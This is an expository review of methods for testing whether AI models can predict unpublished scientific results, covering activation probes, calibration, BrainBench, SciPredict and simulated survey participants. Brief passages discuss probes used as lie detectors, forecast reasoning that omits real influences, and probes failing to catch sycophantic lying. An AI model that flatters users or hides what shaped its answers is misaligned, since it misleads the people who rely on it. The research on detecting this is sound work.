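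The tester now applies the probe to the unpublished results for the first time and compares its output with the model's stated confidence in the same predictions. The probe must not read any text that already contains the model's answer or probability, because it could pick these up from the text. Sarfati and colleagues checked for this with the model GLM-4.7-Flash. Over 2,960 forecasts, the probe's AUC was 0.10 higher than that of stated confidence. When they kept only the 423 forecasts that had a usable stated confidence and no answer in the reasoning, the advantage shrank to 0.055, and its confidence interval included zero.

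Their main experiment used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast news events, and 302 questions with ten forecasts each. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. However, this comparison favours the probe because it was trained on a large set of graded forecasts, while the stated figures were not corrected using such data. A short table that converts 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 might remove much of the difference in calibration without requiring access to the model's internals.

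The same team did correct the stated figures in an experiment on mathematics. For a model they had trained to state its confidence, the corrected figures were slightly better calibrated than the probe's (ECE 0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked the answers best (AUC 0.93 against 0.87 for the next best measure). The team members work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. Both companies benefit from a favourable result, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

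### Whether probes survive a change of domain

A probe that works on familiar questions may fail on new ones, and unpublished research will often raise new ones. Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions, then tested them on other subjects without retraining. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, AUC was 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on naming the country a city belongs to and 0.77 on Olympic medals. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the best of the other models reached only 0.60. More training data didn't help. Predicting an experiment probably involves recalling facts and reasoning from them, so a probe trained on trivia may miss errors in the reasoning.

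Most studies of this kind change several things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the changes within medicine. Their probes had an average AUC of 0.775 on their training material, exam questions in textbook prose. Moving to medical specialties absent from the training data lowered the AUC by 0.03, and rewriting the questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or casual chat lowered it by about 0.10. A second set of exam questions lowered it by 0.12, and a third set, from Indian medical entrance exams, lowered it by 0.21, leaving the probes with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting some of the Indian questions in the style of the original exam made no difference. By elimination, the researchers suspect that the drop comes from how the Indian exams' wrong answers were written.

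This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe on research predictions, because all three sets were four-option medical exams and it would still have been hard to guess beforehand which move would break the probe. Results from other work are also mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes held up reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently in new domains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a baseline of always giving the more common label. On another dataset, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage, while those for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that baseline. Style may also matter more than the medical results suggest, since *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter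 model to chance performance.

A probe can do worse than chance on a new kind of question. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on common misconceptions had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on a set of invented answers to questions about a passage, so they tended to rank the false answers above the true ones. A new probe trained on that second set reached 0.99, which shows that the model's activations did separate true from false answers, but along a different direction from the one the first probes had learned. Training on several datasets at once improved transfer, which suggests training the probe on experiments from many fields. The tester can then leave out one field at a time to estimate how the probe would do on a field outside its training data.

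Sarfati and colleagues report somewhat more encouraging results on forecasting. On questions from two news sources outside the training data, the probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 for sports and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera. But the probe's calibration error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times its error on familiar ones. A lab would still need outcomes from its own kind of experiment before relying on the probe's probabilities.

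### When the probe and the model disagree

If a model says it is 90% sure of a prediction and a validated probe gives 40%, the activations may contain information about correctness that the stated figure lacks, or the two measures may mostly differ in scale. The difference alone doesn't show that the model is concealing doubt. For GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues found that the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of stated confidence after they removed forecasts whose reasoning leaked a probability. Rescaling the stated figures without changing their order couldn't remove this difference in AUC, so the activations did contain information about correctness that the figures lacked. For Eternis-Forecaster, the two AUCs were equal, so a difference between the two percentages may be mostly a matter of scale. Measures with equal AUCs can still make errors on different questions, and the tester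 can check for this by testing whether the two together predict better than either alone.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers one explanation for such gaps. It cites a finding that the direction in the activations that tracks correctness is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, and concludes that models have information about their correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. This is plausible for the models in question, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters and state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

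But a probe also contains knowledge that the tester put into it. Suppose the model does badly on cell-culture experiments. Its activations reveal that a question is about cell culture, and the probe has learned from the graded examples, whose grades the model never saw, that such predictions usually fail. The probe's low score would then be accurate and useful, but it wouldn't show that the model doubted the prediction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* summarises a more general objection from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2023 that existing lie-detection probes fail to generalise and are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

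The case for calling a probe a lie detector is even weaker. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly moved the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change, but the probe's estimate did, usually in the same direction as the forecast. They call the probes lie detectors on this basis. However, comparing the forecasts with and without the article also shows that it mattered, and reasoning that omits an influence may be incomplete without being dishonest. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) is more cautious. Its probes detected that a model was working from corrupted input when the model's stated confidence did not reveal it, but the paper stresses that reading such a state is different from predicting what the model will do.

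Agreement between the probe's figure and the model's own is only modest reassurance, because both may be high if the model has misunderstood the experiment. Probes may also miss the falsehoods that would matter most to someone relying on an AI's advice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on several kinds of factual truth transferred well to one another but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Including examples of sycophancy in the probes' training data fixed this, so the tester has to anticipate the problem.

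### How many questions a test needs

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If 20 of 40 predictions come true, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 15 percentage points either way, so the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 35% or as high as 65%. Estimates of calibration are even rougher because the questions have to be divided by confidence level. Spreading 40 questions evenly over five ranges of confidence leaves eight in each, with a margin of about 35 points. COS warns against drawing strong conclusions about calibration from the 41 claims in its third round.

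The next table gives the margin for an observed rate near 50% and for the Brier score of the model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Number of questions | Margin on a rate near 50% | Margin on a Brier score of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±0.057 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±0.036 |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±0.025 |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±0.018 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±0.011 |

That model's true advantage over a constant forecast of 0.5 is 0.04. With 40 questions, the margin of error is larger than this advantage, so the test will often miss it. About 165 questions give an 80% chance of detecting it. AUC is no easier to estimate precisely. With 20 true and 20 false claims, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.16, and even with 200 statements, Mishra and colleagues had intervals of roughly 0.06 either way.

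Comparing two forecasters, such as an AI and a group of experts, usually takes more questions because the differences are small. Giving both the same questions helps, since hard questions then lower both scores. If exactly one of the two is right on 30% of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy requires about 230 questions, and a five-point difference requires about 940. SciPredict's 405 questions would be enough to detect the ten-point difference but not the five-point one.

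These figures assume that the questions are independent. Claims from one paper tend to have correlated outcomes, and so do experiments from one lab that share a method. Repeated answers to one question add even less information than related questions do. Sarfati and colleagues scored 3,020 forecasts, but these covered only 302 questions, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. A tester with a fixed budget should generally add more experiments before collecting more answers about the same ones.

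## Choosing the real abstract: BrainBench and its expert comparison

A team led from University College London built BrainBench to test whether language models can predict neuroscience results better than neuroscientists can. The team presented two results, one real and one altered, and asked which was real. This makes scoring simple because nobody has to judge whether a written prediction is close enough to the truth. However, a model may be able to spot the real result without knowing much about what the experiment was likely to find.

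### How an item works

Each of the 200 main items starts from an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. A neuroscientist copies the abstract and changes the result but not the background or methods. In an invented example, researchers train rats to fear a tone, block a receptor in the rats' brains and play the tone again. The rats freeze less in the original abstract and more in the altered copy.

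Luo and colleagues wanted the altered abstracts to be wrong but still coherent. The editor therefore has to change every sentence that depends on the result, because a later mention of "this decrease" would give the answer away. The editor also has to avoid altered results that may be true alongside the original. For example, a brain-imaging study that reports activity in one region may have found activity in another and not mentioned it. GPT-4 made another 100 items under similar instructions, and eight of its versions matched a neuroscientist's word for word.

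The experts saw the competing passages in blue and green, clicked on the one they believed was real, and rated their confidence and expertise on sliders. Each model read the two versions separately, after a line telling it that it was a neuroscientist. The team then calculated which version the model predicted better, instead of asking it a question.

### Turning perplexity into a choice and a confidence

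The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text X made of t tokens (words or word-pieces),

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. The same number comes from multiplying all the probabilities together, inverting the product and taking the t-th root.

If a model gives the four words "the rats froze less" probabilities of 0.8, 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. If the last word is "more" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the product is 1/80 and the perplexity is 2.99. The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, "less", and its confidence is the difference between the two perplexities, 0.99.

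In a real abstract, one word affects perplexity much less. If the text has 250 tokens and a perplexity of 10, making one word five times less likely raises the perplexity only to 10.06. If the abstract is harder to predict, with a perplexity of 20, the same change raises it to 20.13. The model's choice is equally well supported in both cases, but the second difference is twice as large. Shorter abstracts also produce larger differences. So this measure of confidence depends partly on features of the abstract unrelated to the result.

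To see whether confidence tracked accuracy, Luo and colleagues ranked each model's 200 differences, divided them into 20 groups of ten and calculated the accuracy in each group. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence for all 15 models and for the experts. Because ranks discard the size of the differences, this result shows discrimination but not calibration.

The team also fitted logistic regressions, which convert a perplexity difference into a probability of being right, and took the positive slopes as further evidence of calibration. To test calibration properly, they would need to apply the fitted formula to new items and compare its probabilities with the outcomes. A tester could also use the model's own probabilities directly. In the example, "less" is five times as likely as "more", which makes it 83% likely if those are the only possibilities. When an abstract has several altered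 words, these ratios multiply and will often imply near-certainty, so the tester would have to check these probabilities against outcomes too.

### What the models and experts scored

The 15 models came from four families (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) first released between November 2022 and September 2023. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table also includes some smaller models that Luo and colleagues tested for comparison.

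| Test-taker | Accuracy on the 200 main items |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 81.4% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 70.5% |
| Experts, most expert fifth of answers | 66.2% |
| All 171 experts | 63.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 63% |

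All 15 models beat the experts' average, both overall and in each of the five branches of neuroscience that the journal covers. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 20 points for the gap, but this accounts only for variation among the models. A different set of 200 abstracts could move a model's score by about five points either way, and the experts' average, based on 1,011 answers, has a margin of error of about three points. A fairer interval for the gap is perhaps 12 to 24 points, which still leaves the models well ahead. The team did not preregister the study, which matters more for the smaller effects than for this one.

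Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as models with up to 180 billion, while most models with fewer than 7 billion did worse. Phi-3 is the exception, which the researchers attribute to the quality of its training data. But Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, after all the test abstracts had appeared, so that data may have included some of them.

The versions tuned for conversation scored two to four points lower than the base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that this tuning interferes with scientific inference. The tuning may instead only distort the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary prose. In that case, the tuned models would score lower under this method but might do as well as the base models if asked directly which result was real.

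The team also tried to improve Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model by training it further on 332,807 neuroscience abstracts and 123,085 full articles, published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 3 percentage points higher than the original. The team reported this gain as significant, but their statistical test compared how predictable the correct abstracts were to the model before and after the training. The test shows that neuroscience prose became more predictable to the model, which is expected after training on 1.3 billion tokens of it. On 200 items, the higher score is a net gain of six correct answers. That would be significant at the usual 5% level only if BrainGPT correctly answered six items the original had missed and missed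 none the original had answered correctly.

BrainBench scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. One obstacle is that scoring requires the probability of every word in a text, which companies often withhold. Another is the age of the items. A recent model may have read the 2023 abstracts, and Luo and colleagues recommend refreshing such tests regularly. Scores from an unrelated test with the same name are also easy to mistake for neuroscience scores. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, gave models 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3%.

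A more relevant recent test is *NIBench* (2026), which includes a comparison of how well Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model from each company make scientific judgments in brain imaging. The models had to reach conclusions from data, and the testers also ran them without the data. The runs without data show how many conclusions a model can get right from background knowledge and the wording of the question. The comparison uses only three questions, so it provides little evidence about the models' judgment across neuroscience as a whole.

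### Scientific judgment or patterns in the writing

A results passage can be improbable because the finding is unlikely or because the wording is unusual. Suppose a model assigns the real finding a probability of 0.6 and the opposite finding 0.4. It assigns the original wording a probability of 0.02 given the real finding, and the editor's wording 0.04 given the opposite finding. The original passage then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and the altered one 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, so the scoring rule marks the model wrong even though it gave the real finding the higher probability. A model that cannot predict the finding can also be marked right simply because the edited sentence reads slightly oddly.

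Luo and colleagues tested whether the models could pick the real abstract from the altered sentences alone. When they removed the background and methods, the models did much worse. Mixing in sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience also lowered accuracy, though by less. The models were therefore using details of the particular study, not just odd phrases or the general subject.

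However, those details include framing as well as the experiment's design. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they usually choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that opens by describing how a receptor supports fear learning probably goes on to report that blocking the receptor reduced fear. Removing the opening sentences removes both the methods and this framing, so the test doesn't show which of them the models relied on. A tester could separate them by replacing the opening with a plain description of the experiment written before the data came in. It would also help if the editor reworded the results in both versions, so that neither keeps the authors' phrasing.

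The group's work with small models bears on how much reasoning the task requires. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, only on neuroscience publications. It has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the smallest of the 15 main models. It matched the experts, but only after the researchers rebuilt its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to keep more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole. The ordinary GPT-2, already trained on general web text, did equally well after further training on neuroscience, scoring 63.5%.

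A model this small probably doesn't reason about experiments the way a neuroscientist does. The result suggests that learning which findings tend to go with which methods and terms is enough to match the experts on BrainBench. It is weaker evidence of how the larger models reached 81%. Their extra 18 points might come from wider knowledge, better reasoning or greater sensitivity to how scientific prose is written. The relationship between the small model's perplexity differences and its correctness was only barely significant, whereas it was strong for the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters. A model can therefore be as accurate as experts even if its confidence gives little indication of which answers to trust.

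Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience results means combining many weak signals from different parts of the literature. If they are right, letting a model reason step by step should not help much. They did not test this, but it would be worth testing with the reasoning models released since. They also expect the approach to work less well in fields such as mathematics, which depend more on logical deduction.

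In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the neuroscience publications with all the characters in reverse order, so these models read each abstract from its last letter to its first. They did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. The researchers also reported that the backward models agreed less with human experts about which items were hard (a correlation of 0.05, versus 0.13 for the forward models).

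Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce that second finding in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, after correcting errors in the earlier study, which three of them had written. The earlier study had used a separate tokenizer for the reversed text and left out the marker that opens each text, so the forward and backward models were assigning probabilities to slightly different sequences. The group trained 27 new models with these problems fixed. Forward and backward models again did equally well on BrainBench, but their correlations with the experts were now 0.12 and 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

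It might seem that a model that reads the conclusion before the methods can't be predicting anything, and must be picking up superficial patterns. But this doesn't follow, because the probability of a whole text doesn't depend on reading order. For two words A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

A perfect model of the text would therefore have the same perplexity in both directions. The two versions of a BrainBench abstract share their background and methods. If they are also the same length, comparing their perplexities amounts to comparing how probable each results passage is given that shared text, whichever end the model starts from. The reversed-text studies show that a model can succeed without following a scientist's order of thought, but not whether it succeeds through knowledge of the brain or familiarity with the prose.

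In practice, the two directions agreed closely but not perfectly. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* suggests using such disagreements to detect less trustworthy probabilities. That would be expensive for a large model because it requires training a second one.

The models probably learned real regularities about neuroscience, because the details of each study helped them and subtle changes to the result often raised their perplexity. But these regularities come from published findings, and journals favour results that fit the authors' expectations. The knowledge that earns a high score on typical abstracts may be of little use for predicting surprising results. The models' accuracy on items where a specialist's obvious guess was wrong would show how much this matters.

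### What a fair expert baseline needs

A claim that models surpass experts depends as much on who the experts are as on how well the models perform. Luo and colleagues recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter, and excluded 31 for failing attention checks, not using the rating sliders or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 43 faculty or academic staff. Each answered nine items, six of them from the main set. The table compares this design with a stricter test.

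| Feature | BrainBench | A stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Specialism | Experts answered items from across neuroscience | Each expert answers items from their own speciality |
| Information | Both sides read the same abstract, and experts could not use outside sources | Both sides get the same text and the same saved library of earlier papers |
| Time | The team dropped answers that took under five seconds | Experts take as long as they would over a real decision, and the tester records it |
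| Incentives | The paper lists payment as not applicable | The tester pays more for accurate answers |
| Pooling | The score averages individual answers | The tester reports individual and pooled scores |

The most serious weakness is probably that many of the experts were judging topics outside their specialism. A researcher who studies sleep in flies is an expert in neuroscience, but may know little more than an educated outsider about memory in patients with epilepsy. The 66.2% figure was meant to address this by using only answers from the fifth of people who rated their expertise highest on each item. But this group included self-ratings as low as about 50 out of 100, so many of its members were not claiming to know the topic well. The figure also rests on only about 200 answers, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points. We therefore can't tell from the study whether real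 specialists would have done much better than the average neuroscientist.

What counts as equal information depends on why the model and the experts are being compared. Barring both from looking things up makes sense if a tester wants to know whether the model has absorbed more of the literature than a person has. But a laboratory deciding whether to rely on the model could instead ask a specialist who can spend an afternoon reading related papers, and BrainBench doesn't measure how well that specialist would do. The format also gave the experts one small advantage, because coloured text showed them which words differed.

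Incentives affect the confidence ratings as well as the answers. A volunteer has little reason to think hard about whether to put a slider at 60 or 80. Asking experts for probabilities and paying them according to their Brier score would reward both accuracy and honesty, and would let a tester check their calibration.

Pooling the experts' answers would probably narrow their gap with the models without closing it. BrainBench collected about five expert answers for each main item. If every expert had a 63.4% chance of being right on every item and their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 74% of the time. Experts tend to find the same items hard, though, which reduces the benefit. If they were right 80% of the time on half the items and about 47% on the other half, their average would still be 63.4%, but the majority would be right only 69% of the time. The team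 has published the individual answers, so anyone can calculate the actual figure.

Whether to compare the model with the individual score or the pooled one depends on how the decision would otherwise be made. A scientist who would decide alone should compare the model with an individual, while a company that would convene a panel should compare it with the joint answer the panel reaches after discussion.

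### Combining a person's confidence with a model's

Experts who do worse than a model on average may still be worth consulting if they make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured each item's difficulty for the experts by their accuracy, and for the models by the difference in perplexity. The average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models. With only about five answers per item, the experts' difficulty scores are noisy, which pulls the first correlation toward zero. If the experts' true accuracy varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation without this noise would be about 0.21. The 0.75 may partly reflect features such as abstract length and the number of altered words, which affect every model's perplexity in a similar way. Even so, different items were clearly hard for the experts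 and the models.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used these differences to build joint predictions. Their method gives each team member a signed number for each item. The size of the number is the member's confidence, and the sign is positive for a vote for version A and negative for a vote for version B. For a human H and a model M, the method calculates

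evidence = b + w_H × x_H + w_M × x_M

P(A is real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence))

where the x's are the signed confidences. A logistic regression learns the weights w_H and w_M and the constant b from items with known answers.

Suppose both confidences run from 0 to 1, the constant is 0, and the regression weights are 1 for the human and 2 for the more accurate model. The model votes for A with a confidence of 0.2, and the human votes for B with a confidence of 0.9. The evidence is 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5, so A has a 38% chance of being real and the team picks B. If the human's confidence were only 0.3, the evidence would be +0.1 and the team would pick A. Confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because the weights adjust its scale for each member, but it does have to be higher, on average, when the member is right.

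The experiment used the 100 items that GPT-4 had made, 503 expert answers to them, and three conversational versions of Llama 2. Yáñez and colleagues chose these items and models because they left a smaller gap between humans and machines. They tested the regression on each item using weights fitted on the other 99, so that it was never tested on an item it had learned from. Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. A model also gained more from a human partner than from a second model.

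When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only votes, adding a human no longer reliably helped. For pairs, this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because if two members disagree and their votes have a fixed size, the one with the larger weight always wins, so the pair can't do better than its better member. Confidence lets the weaker member win on the items where it has good reason to. In a second experiment, on recognising objects in distorted photographs, removing confidence did not harm teams of humans and machines. The machines expressed high confidence in most of their answers, so their confidence carried little information.

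These findings are encouraging but come from limited data. The comparisons between teams have very small p-values, but all the teams draw on the same four members and the same 503 answers, so the p-values are weak evidence of how well the method would work on new items. The regression also treats 171 people as a single human teammate, because nobody answered enough questions to get their own weight. Individual weights might work considerably better in a laboratory where the same few scientists make predictions every month.

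The benefit will probably shrink as models improve. Yáñez and colleagues point out that a human can add less to a vastly superior model, and nothing to one that is never wrong. They did not test the method on the best models available at the time. A laboratory using a current model would have to refit the weights on its own past experiments, and might find that its scientists' votes should count for very little.

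## Predicting the outcome itself in natural and social science

BrainBench gives a choice between two finished results, one of them real, but a researcher planning an experiment has only the design and must predict the outcome. SciPredict tests AI models on roughly that task in physics, chemistry and biology, and several other studies have tested predictions of the results of experiments on people.

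### What a SciPredict question looks like

Sehwag and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, took half of SciPredict's 405 questions from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for a written prediction and 28% ask for a number. Forecasters receive a description of the setup, a list of what the researchers measured, and the question.

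In one biology question, researchers compare white-faced capuchin monkeys with brown capuchins. To measure social tolerance, they scatter pieces of apple over a small area and count how many monkeys feed there together. They also give the monkeys three puzzle boxes that take one to three steps to open. The options are that the two species do equally well on both measures, that white-faced capuchins do better on both, that they do worse on both, or that they are more tolerant but worse at the puzzles. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins do worse on both.

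A forecaster can narrow the options without knowing much about monkeys. The researchers set out to study how tolerance relates to problem-solving, so they probably found that the two go together, which leaves two options. Some versions of the test add background facts. Here, these include that brown capuchins use tools and are notably tolerant of one another while doing so, which points to the right option.

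The other formats leave less room for this kind of inference. One question is how far the output of a light modulator drifts in 16 minutes. The original paper gave no margin of error, so the question's author accepts any answer within 10% of 8 decibels (7.2 to 8.8). Another is what happens to fear in mice when researchers switch the dopamine input to two parts of the amygdala on or off. The scoring guide lists seven points, including that one of the four manipulations has no reliable effect. Each written answer receives a single verdict of right or wrong, so a model could get most of these points right and still fail. If it had an 80% chance of getting each point right, independently of the others, it would get all seven only 21% of the time.

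### What a score of 20% means

The table shows some of the scores when forecasters had no background facts.

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% |
| Human experts | about 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% |
| Random guesses on multiple-choice questions, everything else wrong | 10–13% |

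The last row follows from the format, since the multiple-choice questions have three or four options and make up 40% of the test. The weakest of the 15 models scores barely above that row.

The experts scored 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. These figures are consistent with 82 correct answers out of 405, so the team apparently scored one expert answer per question. If so, the experts' average has a margin of error of about four points, and Gemini 3 Pro's five-point lead could still be due to chance.

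Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by subfield, so their human baseline should be stronger than BrainBench's, where people answered questions from across neuroscience. About three-quarters of the experts had doctorates. But the matching was sometimes loose. The team's list of experts' specialisms includes zoology under both particle physics and optics.

The public leaderboard for SciPredict, the test by Sehwag and colleagues, lists only the same 15 models. Scale AI's evaluation site, Scale Labs, has scores for the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but on a test of visual reasoning. Across the original 15, SciPredict scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Newer models would therefore probably do better on SciPredict, but the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, too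 little to estimate well how much better. Newer models may also have been trained on the 2025 papers behind the questions.

### Background facts and a model as grader

The experts who wrote the questions also selected background facts for each experiment. Giving the models these facts improved every model's accuracy, by about three percentage points on average, or roughly 12 more correct answers out of 405. When the models wrote their own background first, most did worse than with no background. Adding this background to the experts' facts rarely helped.

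The models had already learned more than 70% of the facts the experts supplied. Yet most did better with the full list than with only the facts they hadn't learned. Perhaps a reminder helps a model apply what it has learned. The choice of facts may also hint at the result, because the question writers had read it before deciding which facts mattered. Someone building a test from held-back results could avoid this by asking a colleague who doesn't know the outcome to choose the background facts.

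Gemini 3 Pro graded all the written answers, including its own, against the experts' scoring guides. Because it also had the highest score, Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, which makes it less likely that Gemini favoured its own answers. The two graders could still share a bias, such as leniency towards vague answers that sound right. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing who wrote each answer. Grading bias can affect only the written answers, which make up about a third of the test.

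The team also used a model to classify the mistakes, and it found logical flaws in 87% of wrong answers. That figure deserves less weight than the accuracy scores, because sound reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong prediction. A model that is given only failed predictions will also tend to find fault with the reasoning.

### Ratings that sorted the experts' answers but not the models'

Models gave confidence and feasibility ratings from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 4.42, although only a quarter of its answers were right. The background facts raised its accuracy by two points and its average confidence to 4.43. For the models as a group, confidence predicted accuracy no better than the feasibility ratings did.

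The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% to about 80%. They can't have given the top rating to many more than a fifth of the questions, because 80% accuracy on a fifth and 5% on the rest would already produce their overall accuracy of about 20%. They probably scored above 5% on the middle ratings, which would make the top group smaller still. The 80% figure therefore comes from about 80 answers at most, though even 40 would be enough to rule out luck as the reason for so large a difference.

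Models were also right more often on questions that experts had rated as feasible or easy, even though the models' own ratings didn't identify these questions. A laboratory could therefore ask a specialist whether an outcome is predictable before asking a model to predict it. Consulting the specialist would usually take much less time than running the experiment.

Part of this pattern may come from the question formats. Random guessing on a typical mix of SciPredict questions would be right at least 10% of the time, so a score of 5% on the questions experts called infeasible suggests that fewer of those were multiple-choice. Numerical questions were generally the hardest for models and were probably hard for people too. An expert who rated every numerical question as infeasible and every multiple-choice one as feasible would appear to have good judgment about individual experiments, even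 though the ratings depended only on format. Comparing ratings with accuracy within each format would show how much of the pattern remains.

The experts may also have had better information. Sehwag and colleagues barred the models from searching the web, but in a sample answer they print, an expert cites figures from earlier articles. The question asks for a ratio that physicists measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4 because an earlier run at the same detector had given about 0.4, and rated the question as very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Using the earlier result is good forecasting, but a model that couldn't look it up had less information for both its answer and its rating.

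### Simulating the participants in an experiment

A model can predict the results of an experiment on people by imitating the participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer used this approach in a July 2026 *Nature* study. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects.

According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen*, a German news report, GPT-4 received the design of each experiment, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants. Each profile gave an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, and GPT-4 answered as that person. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions. For example, if simulated people who read a message about floods rate a climate tax 58 out of 100 on average, and those who read a neutral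 text rate it 50, the predicted effect of the message is eight points.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't fully explain the model's accuracy. Some open-weight models also did well, and other researchers can keep a fixed copy of such a model to repeat the work. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85, but that figure comes from a slightly different set of 476 effects and is not the published result.

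Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. This agrees with the finding that neuroscientists could improve on a model's BrainBench choices. He also notes that GPT-4's accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

### How a forecast can rank effects well and get their sizes wrong

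GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters overestimated too, taz reports. This is compatible with a high correlation, because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

Here p is a predicted effect, a is the actual effect, and p̄ and ā are their averages. Doubling every prediction doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so r stays the same. The table gives an invented example with five messages, where each effect is a change in points on a 100-point scale.

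| Message | Actual effect | Predicted effect | Half the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with actual effects | | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average error | | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Somebody who predicted an effect of 2 for every message would have an average error of 1.2. That is a lower average error in effect size than the original predictions had, even though it doesn't show which message works best.

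The original predictions are good enough as they stand for a charity choosing which of the five messages to test, but not for a team deciding how many participants to recruit. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team that expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people it needs. If it aimed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, its actual chance would be about 29%.

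The example also shows why we can't compare these correlations with SciPredict's accuracy. The forecasts in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with the results, but only one in five would be correct if predictions had to be within 10% of the actual effect, as in the modulator question.

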